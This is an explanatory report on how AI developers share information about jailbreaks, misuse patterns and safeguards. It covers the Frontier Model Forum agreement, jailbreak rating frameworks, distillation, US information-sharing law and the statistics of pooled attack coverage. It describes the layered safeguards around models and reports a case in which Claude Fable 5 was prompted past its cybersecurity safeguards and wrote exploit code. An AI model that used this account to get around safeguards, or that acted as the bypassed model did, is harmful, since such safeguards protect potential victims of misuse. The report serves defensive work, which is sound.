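# Threat-intelligence sharing among AI developers: wider coverage against correlated defenses

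## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the reason to share what is known about them

Threat-intelligence sharing among AI developers means that companies building large AI models exchange information about people who misuse those models and about how to stop them. The term "threat intelligence" comes from computer security, where it means information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, which defenders gather so they can act on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make competing models (Claude, GPT and Gemini, respectively), but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try all three, and what one company learns from the attempt would often be useful to the other two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *FMF Information Sharing* that its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share such information.

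Sharing what is known about jailbreaks helps developers prepare for attacks they would not otherwise have heard of. But developers who learn from the same reports and install the same fixes may end up with the same gaps.

### The safeguards a request meets

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers stack several around each model they release because each one lets some attacks through. Engineers call this defense in depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-6 Astra model, gives one of the fuller public accounts of such a stack. A request to Astra meets roughly the following safeguards.

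The help a model gives depends first on who is asking. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive help with cybersecurity and biology for users it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

The next safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories. Astra uses a fast classifier to scan every conversation and check only whether it is about a dangerous subject, meaning biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

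Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by having people or other AI systems rate the answers, then rewarding the kind that rate well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this refusal training as the first line of defense, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. According to the paper, separate classifiers for inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models.

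Another kind of classifier can monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, while the model is writing. If the activations resemble those that precede harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI uses this method for higher-risk cases and has to train the activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models.

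If the fast classifier has flagged the subject, a second model trained to reason about safety also checks the finished answer. It classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Afterwards, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban them.

Defenders looking for holes in their own software type much the same things as attackers, so a developer that blocked anything suspicious would close many gaps but also block defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get by. Users experience these blocks as needless refusals. Deciding how many such requests to block takes judgment, and two developers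 worried about the same threats may well decide differently.

Much of the defense sits outside the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers set by training, but different safeguards. Fable is for the public, and Mythos, with some restrictions relaxed, is for vetted users. Developers could in principle share a classifier that reads plain text, because it could also work in front of a competitor's model. Refusal training is part of the model and can't be separated from it, and an activation classifier works only with the model it was trained for.

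### Jailbreaks and misuse patterns

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI sometimes uses the word for prompts that get past refusal training alone, even though the classifiers around a released model may still block them. The first definition is more useful for comparing companies, because an attacker has to get past all of a company's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers sometimes succeed by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

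Jailbreaks vary widely in reach. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests that the company blocks out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each task. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expects to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks a fully robust model is probably impossible, and OpenAI says it aims to make universal jailbreaks take an attacker considerable time and effort to find.

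Some misuse involves no jailbreak. A misuse pattern is a way of using a model that does harm across many requests, even if no single request breaks a rule. For example, one request to rewrite a political post is ordinary, but ten thousand of them from accounts that one group controls are an influence operation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method for catching such patterns, in which Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyzes the summaries together. OpenAI's threat model for Astra likewise includes users who combine permitted steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. Because these cases involve no forbidden prompt that developers could list, what they can share is a description of the conduct.

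Defenders deal with both problems best once they have seen an example. Developers usually harden a model through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues point out that this requires specific examples of how the model fails, so attackers keep finding new methods and developers keep training against them. An example that another company already holds is therefore useful, and asking for it probably takes less work than finding it again.

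### Why each developer sees only part of the attacks

A developer learns most directly from its own traffic. OpenAI builds test sets from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Anthropic looks for accounts with unusual activity. Neither company has the other's logs, and they have different users who do partly different things, so an attack may be common on one service before anyone tries it on the other.

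Developers also attack their own systems, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI generated some of its test attacks with AI models instructed to get past GPT models specifically. Much of its in-house red-teaming used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot see. Four private firms also tested Astra and received feedback on which layer had blocked them. This kind of testing is thorough but covers only one company's system.

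Developers also get information from outsiders. Anthropic runs a bug bounty program, which pays people who report weaknesses and offers substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks. It also hires vendors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new ones. Another developer, with different bounty hunters and vendors, will learn about different weaknesses.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a small example of one company reporting a gap in another's safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, but researchers at Amazon still found a way to prompt the model past them. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic rated the bypass as minor because weaker models could do the same work without it.

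Some misuse may be nearly invisible to any single company. If someone plans an intrusion with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company sees only part of the activity.

Coverage is the share of existing attacks that a developer knows of and defends against. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody has the complete list of attacks. But if developers' partial lists differ, pooling them should raise coverage for everyone.

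### What there is to share

A developer that has found an attack knows up to four things about it and can share any one without the others.

A developer may know who is behind an attack. The Frontier Model Forum classes this information under "threats", a category that covers threat actors and the technical traces they leave. Another developer can use it to search its own logs for the same people, while its classifiers and refusal training stay the same.

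A developer may know how an attack works, but the Forum files that information separately, under vulnerabilities. An attack report describes an attack but not how to stop it, so whoever receives one still has to check whether the attack works on their own model and, if it does, design a defense.

A third matter is how severe the attack is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score rises with how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating. A shared rating helps a busy team decide what to look at first, but it has to be shared with care because the first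 criterion depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

A developer may also know how to stop the attack. A shared fix is a mitigation, classifier, rule or training set that several developers take from one source, so they all end up with the same defense. When developers share only who is attacking, how, and how severe the attacks are, each recipient still has to build its own defense.

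The Fable 5 case shows the difference between an attack report and a shared fix. Amazon's researchers supplied an attack report describing a method, and Anthropic responded by training a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases but flags more innocent coding requests than before. If Anthropic had then given the classifier to other developers, and it had worked on their models, it would have been a shared fix, and those developers would have inherited its mistakes as well as its strengths. The distinction is not always clear, because some reports are closer to a fix than others. A report with one example leaves the reader nearly all the work of building a defense, whereas a file of ten thousand examples, ready for training, leaves much less.

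### Two developers and a hundred attacks

Suppose there are two developers and 100 attacks. Each developer misses 20 of the attacks, so each has a coverage of 80%. Four attacks get past both developers. An attack that defeats the defenses of every developer considered, as these four do, is called a joint failure. If it gets past at least one developer, it is an any-developer failure, and there are 36 of these, including the four joint failures. An any-developer failure is enough for an attacker who is free to choose a target.

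Now the two developers tell each other about the attacks they know, and each builds its own defense against the ones it had been missing. If all of those defenses work, only the four attacks that neither knew about remain. Coverage rises to 96%, and any-developer failures fall from 36 to four. The joint failures are the same four as before, but now both developers miss exactly the same attacks.

This is correlated failure, which means that two defenses fail on the same attacks more often than they would if their failures were independent. Before pooling, the failures were independent. Each developer missed 20 attacks in a hundred, and both missed the same four, as independence would predict. After pooling, each misses only four in a hundred, but they are the same four, while independence would predict an overlap of well under one. The correlation went up only because the separate gaps closed,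 so nobody is worse off.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Two layers that miss the same things protect little better than one. OpenAI can do this because it builds both layers, but no developer can do it for the whole industry.

In a variant of the example, the developers don't exchange attack reports and instead both replace what they had with a single shared classifier. It misses ten attacks, the original four plus six that at least one of the developers used to stop.

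| | Coverage of each developer | Any-developer failures | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 80% | 36 | 4 |
| After pooling attack reports | 96% | 4 | 4 |
| After adopting one shared fix | 90% | 10 | 10 |

The shared fix is a clear improvement on the starting point by the first two measures, but a good deal worse by the third. Which measure should count depends on the attacker. Someone who can go from one company to the next needs only one model whose safeguards fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, makes this point in its subtitle: "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Both ways of sharing help against that attacker. Joint failures matter where a second developer's working defense would have helped, for instance where a customer uses one company's model to check another's output.

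The example also assumes a fixed list of a hundred attacks, but real attackers keep inventing new ones. When an attack appears that neither developer has seen, whether it beats one or both will depend on how similar their defenses have become.

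## What AI developers share, and through which bodies

What developers tell each other partly determines how alike their defenses become. The best-documented channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that it still had those six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

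### The agreement of March 2025

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum intended it to help companies share safety information from the start, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies.

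The agreement goes further by letting members exchange, in confidence, material they would not publish. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a jailbreak does not have to tell the other five.

Members may exchange only information that falls into one of three categories. The "vulnerabilities" category covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a developer's training data. The "threats" category covers attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, and the people behind those attempts.

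The remaining category, "capabilities of concern", covers dangerous things a model can do, rather than attacks on models. Examples are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack and acting autonomously. If one company finds that its newest model can do a step of weapons work that older models could not, the others have a reason to test their own models for the same ability before release.

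The Forum deliberately limits the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams building defenses against those risks and gives them information they can act on. The Forum expects that with a vague mandate, members would send each other too many reports of little value.

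That is a reasonable argument, but influence operations and ordinary fraud are so unlike nuclear or biological threats that the agreement probably doesn't cover them, although sharing information would help with both.

Membership also limits what the agreement can do. The six members do not include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer. Meserole cited a report that attackers had already used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The information members share cannot improve the safeguards of a company that doesn't receive it. The Forum has said it wants to bring in other frontier developers, and in May 2026 it was still working on that.

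### What a recipient may do with the information

Members may use what they receive only in certain ways. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine of them in its May brief.

| Permitted use | What it allows a recipient to do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build up threat intelligence, such as profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Train against known safety gaps, including on synthetic data |
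| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety benchmarks and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Improve defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Support responsible development and independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
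| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix gaps in its own systems |

All nine are restricted to safety and security. The restriction matters most for capabilities of concern. A company that tells its rivals about a surprising new ability in its model also hints at what they could build next, and few companies would share that if rivals could pass it to their product teams.

Training on shared jailbreaks changes a model more deeply than any other use of them. A member that receives thirty jailbreaks from a competitor can have an AI model write several thousand variations, known as synthetic data, and pair each with a proper refusal. It can then fine-tune its own model, which means training the finished model further on this smaller set of examples. Thirty examples would be too few to teach the model much beyond those exact prompts, but several thousand may teach it to recognize the method.

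Another member might do the same with those thirty jailbreaks. Both companies' training sets would then come from the same thirty prompts, though the sets would differ because each company would generate and select its own variations.

Other permitted uses, such as searching logs for a known attacker or rehearsing the response to an incident, do not change the model. The Forum allows both kinds of use and requires neither. Two members who receive the same report could therefore respond in almost the same way, or so differently that their defenses become hardly more alike.

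### What members have exchanged so far

The Frontier Model Forum's short *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the fullest public account of what has passed through the channel. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A repository gives the recipient more to train on than a single attack report would. The Forum does not describe the safety protocols, but the name suggests measures that one company uses and another could copy, which would make them close to shared fixes.

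The Forum also used the agreement to develop new guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology, along with evaluation datasets. Dual-use prompts are questions that a student or defender might ask as easily as an attacker. This work could affect members' defenses more than sharing a jailbreak would, because common guidance and a common test would lead companies to set similar limits on answering such questions.

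The update omits how many reports members exchanged and whether any safeguards measurably improved. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not describe any. Its *Publications* page listed no further progress report as of September 2026.

Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of what members had fixed would also show attackers what they had been slow to fix. But publishing a few summary figures would reveal very little. The most useful would be the share of jailbreaks received from other members that worked on the recipient's own model, which would show how often members learn about gaps in their own defenses. Without a figure like that, the only evidence that the agreement has raised coverage is the Forum's own claim.

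The Forum has described its plans in more detail than its results. It wants to try sharing with companies outside its membership, explore exchanges with governments, and distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. By May it planned to "develop, host and distribute" a broader range of safety tools. If those include classifiers or training sets, the Forum will go from passing on information to supplying shared fixes.

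### The exchange about distillation

Members also use the Forum to counter adversarial distillation, which threatens their business. Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Developers distill their own models to make smaller ones. Developers call it adversarial when an outsider does it against the terms of service.

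In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

The companies have a commercial motive. US officials estimate the losses from unauthorized distillation at billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of the newspaper's unnamed sources. Meserole also made a safety argument to Congress. Distillation passes on the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, so an attacker with a distilled copy of a strong model doesn't need a jailbreak. If the student's maker releases it openly, anyone can run it without a company monitoring its use.

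The March 2025 agreement may not cover this exchange. Distillation fits the wording of the "threats" category fairly well, since it involves unauthorized use of a model. But the agreement exists to manage risks to national security and public safety, not lost revenue, so the companies would have to rely on the safety argument.

Sharing information about distillation should do little to make companies' defenses alike, because a company most needs to know who is behind the accounts and what their traffic looks like. But if the companies all adopted the same detection rule, a distiller who learned to stay under its threshold at one company could do so at all of them.

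### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 to give developers a shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The framework applies only to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. A reviewer gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the two ends of each scale.

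| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable as one running without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
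| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope together measure severity, and the two "ease" scores measure likelihood. The reviewer adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating just because it is well known and easy to use.

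For example, if a jailbreak gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, the capability gain is zero unless the model does this better than the services attackers can already buy on the black market. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain can still do harm, but that a company's usual policies and ordinary security ratings are enough to deal with it.

The Forum's framework uses nearly the same four criteria as the draft scale Anthropic published in July 2026, but combines the scores differently. Anthropic stops scoring if the capability gain is zero, and otherwise adds the four scores and treats the total as a minimum. Its staff may raise the rating, for example when they see no way to fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. Under the Forum's rules, a small capability gain also limits the rating, so a broad, well-known jailbreak that helps attackers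 only slightly could rate higher on Anthropic's scale than on the Forum's.

A jailbreak's rating transfers less easily between companies than a description of the method does. Capability gain depends on what the jailbroken model can do, so the same jailbreak may score three on the strongest model and zero on a weaker one. A company that hears of a jailbreak rated critical elsewhere still has to test it on its own model and rate it again.

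The Forum is taking comments on the draft framework until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will also test the framework on different jailbreaks. The framework does not cover biological and chemical jailbreaks, which members may also share.

### Channels beyond the Forum

Several other bodies exchange information about AI and security, or plan to, and they handle rather different things.

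| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | In force since March 2025 |
| SAFE | More than 120 technology organizations back it | AI security incidents, near misses, defensive guidance | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | AI and security companies, infrastructure operators, US agencies | Software flaws found with AI, and patches for them | Launched in July 2026 |
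| AI-ISAC | AI companies and the US government | Threats involving AI | Planned, with no date |

SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is the body most likely to pass on defenses along with reports. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company NVIDIA leads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and reviewers would work out together what had gone wrong. SAFE might then publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies and reference configurations for anyone to adopt, most of which are shared fixes. In August, the backers had draft principles and were openly inviting others to help develop them.

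Two security specialists who welcomed the plan valued different parts of it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought reports of near misses would be the most useful, because companies rarely publish accounts of an AI agent that tested a boundary and failed to get through. Krell added that there is often no fix to install after such a failure. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security expected SAFE to reduce duplicated defensive work. It probably would, and the saved work would matter to a small company. But teams that solve the same problem separately sometimes find different solutions, and SAFE's published rules would reduce that variety.

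Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for flaws that people use AI to find in ordinary software. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. The White House would not name the companies involved. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and helps get patches to software vendors and operators quickly.

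It does not cover jailbreaks, although AI developers take part. It is still a useful comparison because correlated defenses are much less of a concern there. Everyone who runs the same version of a program already has the same flaw, so giving them all the same patch doesn't remove any variety that was protecting them. AI developers start with different models and safeguards, so sharing fixes could reduce the variety that protects them.

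The US government also plans an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, which the administration's AI Action Plan called for. Firms in a sector use ISACs to exchange security information, and this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that Nick Andersen, then an executive assistant director at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had no timeline for the center. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed a separate group of their own. The government does not appear to have launched the center since.

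The companies already have a group of their own. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. Meserole runs one of the existing channels and so has a stake in this advice, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress gives it some support.

Government involvement may also bring reporting duties. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the president's advisers were discussing national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep incident reporting separate from information sharing. Companies report incidents to an authority after something has gone wrong, while sharing goes in every direction and often concerns problems that have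 not yet caused an incident. The Forum expects companies to tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator.

People outside the companies are in a worse position to report jailbreaks than any of these bodies' members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the developers. Some companies run bounty programs, but the Forum's channel is only for its members, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models cannot use it to reach all four.

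Shared standards can also make developers' defenses more alike, even if the developers share no information about attacks. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for an industry body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Such a body would have this effect if it told its members which safeguards to use.

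### What American law protects

Competitors that exchange security information risk being sued over what they disclose or accused of colluding. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks for companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or with each other. The official text on GovInfo requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or a "defensive measure" if the company followed the Act's rules. Because the protection covers defensive measures too, the Act gives companies no reason to prefer sharing attack reports over sharing fixes.

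The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. Its original term ended at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods through temporary funding bills. It has lapsed twice in that time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the bill that set the current deadline.

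A long-term renewal has support in both parties. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and will accept such a renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to bypass the committee by extending the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

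Some key lawmakers worried that this bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another temporary funding bill looked inevitable. Such a bill could extend the Act again, but Congress had not agreed on one. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, which should end Paul's control of the committee.

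The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage to established sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing. Most AI developers are new to it. But the Forum has written its own legal arrangements for its members, and Mondaq suggests that Gold Eagle's participants could rely on contracts if the Act expires.

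### Whether a jailbreak counts, and antitrust

The Act protects only information that fits its definitions, which Congress wrote years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator* reproduces the Act's definition of an indicator as information needed to describe or identify any of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control". A jailbreak is such a method if an AI safeguard counts as a security control, which appears to be unsettled. Daniel thought there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add new ones, including for distillation attacks.

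The Act's antitrust exemption fits some jailbreaks better than others. As the Cyber Policy Portal describes it, the exemption lets private companies exchange indicators and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, but only if the threat is to an information system or the information in one. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware fits well, because the malware would attack someone's computers. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen threatens people, so it fits only if the jailbroken model itself counts as the system under attack. The Forum's agreement covers both kinds, so the Act may protect only part of what its members exchange.

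Distillation raises a different antitrust problem. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about accounts that are copying their models, they are acting together against companies that undercut them on price, whereas sharing information about a jailbreak harms no rival. They may have a good defense, since the accounts are breaking the terms of service, but a plaintiff would have some basis for a claim. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

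The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18 over a different kind of cooperation. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

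The suit concerns the pace of development, not jailbreaks, and an agreement to slow down would restrict what customers can buy, while a jailbreak report does not. The suit may still make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which Meserole had also requested.

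## How pooling fills gaps, and what cybersecurity's sharing centers show

The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on how much its members learn from one another, but researchers have studied the same question in cybersecurity. American banks have exchanged attack reports through a sharing center since 1999, and other industries have since set up their own. Their experience suggests that any one defender sees little of what the others see, so defenders can gain a lot by pooling reports. It also suggests that keeping members involved is hard.

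### From one member's report to everyone's alert

The sharing centers go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton issued in May 1998. Banks, pipelines and power grids had come to depend on computers, and many were privately owned, so the government needed their owners' help to protect them. In a white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) proposed an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to gather companies' reports of attacks and weaknesses, analyze them, remove sensitive details and pass on the results. The administration left the design to the companies but suggested borrowing from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An ISAC on that model would have technical experts but no role in regulation or law enforcement.

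The white paper describes a single center, but industries built separate ones. Financial firms opened the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

Suppose a bank discovers emails that lead its staff to a fake login page. A bank analyst enters the page's address, the servers that sent the emails and a short description in the ISAC's portal, with or without the bank's name. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with other members' reports, remove anything that would identify the victim, and alert the membership. Other banks can then block the address and search their logs to see whether any of their staff visited it.

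Anonymity makes it easier for a bank to admit to an attack that might alarm its customers. The Forum's six members would find it harder to stay anonymous. If a jailbreak exploits a peculiarity of one company's model, its wording alone may reveal which company shared it.

Comparing reports can also reveal a campaign that no single victim would recognize. After cyberattacks on water and wastewater systems in several states in 2026, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that shared information lets the government spot large campaigns and warn other potential victims (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

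The sender decides how widely a report may be shared by marking it with a color from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide.

| Marking | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly, for example in a meeting |
| Amber | People who need to know in the recipient's organization and among its clients (a stricter version leaves out the clients) |
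| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The colors have no legal force of their own. Members respect them mainly because people stop sharing confidential information with anyone who doesn't. AI developers have more reason than banks to use red and amber. If an alert about a web address leaks, the attackers mostly just switch to another address, but a leaked jailbreak is a working attack for anyone who reads it until the developers deal with it.

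A large bank may receive far more indicators (web addresses, file fingerprints and other traces of an attack) than its staff could read. Security teams therefore send them in a machine-readable format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). Each STIX record specifies the type of item it describes, such as an indicator, an attacker or a recommended response, and how it relates to other records. Computers request STIX records from one another using a matching set of rules called TAXII. With both, a bank's software can fetch an alert and block the address it lists before anyone reads the alert. Jin, Kim and colleagues call STIX the de facto standard in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*.

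### Estimating the attacks on nobody's list

Nobody has a complete list of attacks, but two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later fish again. If two fifths of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about two fifths of all the fish in the lake. Similarly, if two fifths of the attacks on the second list also appear on the first, the first list probably covers about two fifths of all attacks.

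Suppose developer A knows 60 attacks, developer B knows 50, and 20 of them are on both lists. A then knows 20 of B's 50, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all attacks, A should know about 40% of those as well. A's 60 attacks would be 40% of the total, which makes the total 150. The formula gets there in one step:

estimated total = (length of A's list × length of B's list) / attacks on both lists = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

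By the same reasoning, B knows 20 of A's 60 attacks, so its coverage is 33%. Together they know 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different attacks. If they pool their lists, A learns of 30 new attacks and B learns of 40. If each can defend against all the attacks it learns about, both reach 60% coverage. The other 60 attacks are on neither list, so pooling wouldn't reveal them.

Each additional member widens coverage, but by less than the one before. If six developers each knew of 40% of attacks, independently of one another, the chance that none of them knew of a given attack would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Pooling would then raise each developer's coverage from 40% to about 95%.

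Real developers are unlikely to do that well, because some attacks are harder for everyone to notice. A and B will probably both list a jailbreak that thousands of people share on a public forum, but both may miss one that a single careful group uses twice a month. Suppose there are 300 attacks, 100 conspicuous and 200 subtle. A notices half of the conspicuous attacks and B notices two fifths, but each notices only one in twenty of the subtle ones.

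| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that exist | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| On A's list | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On B's list | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 20 | 0 or 1 | about 20 |

The lists are as long as before and overlap by about as much, so the formula still gives a total of about 150. The true total is twice that, so pooling gives A and B 30% coverage, half of what they would believe they had. They could not discover the mistake by studying their lists, because the lists contain almost nothing from the missing group.

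The size of the error depends on how far the two developers' blind spots coincide. Let a and b be the average chances that A and B know of an attack. Let c be the covariance of those chances across all attacks, which is positive when the attacks A is likely to know are also the ones B is likely to know. Then, on average:

estimated total ≈ true total × ab / (ab + c)

If the developers' chances are unrelated, c is zero and the estimate is right. In the example, ab is 0.033 and c is 0.035, so the estimate is about half the true value.

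The formula can also give far too high a total when developers see different kinds of attacks. If A mostly sees fraud and B mostly sees hacking attempts, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each is nearly complete for its own subject. Sharing also distorts the estimate, because attacks that A copied from B aren't evidence of what A could have found alone. To use the formula, developers would have to compare the lists they had compiled before telling each other anything.

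### How little security companies' lists overlap

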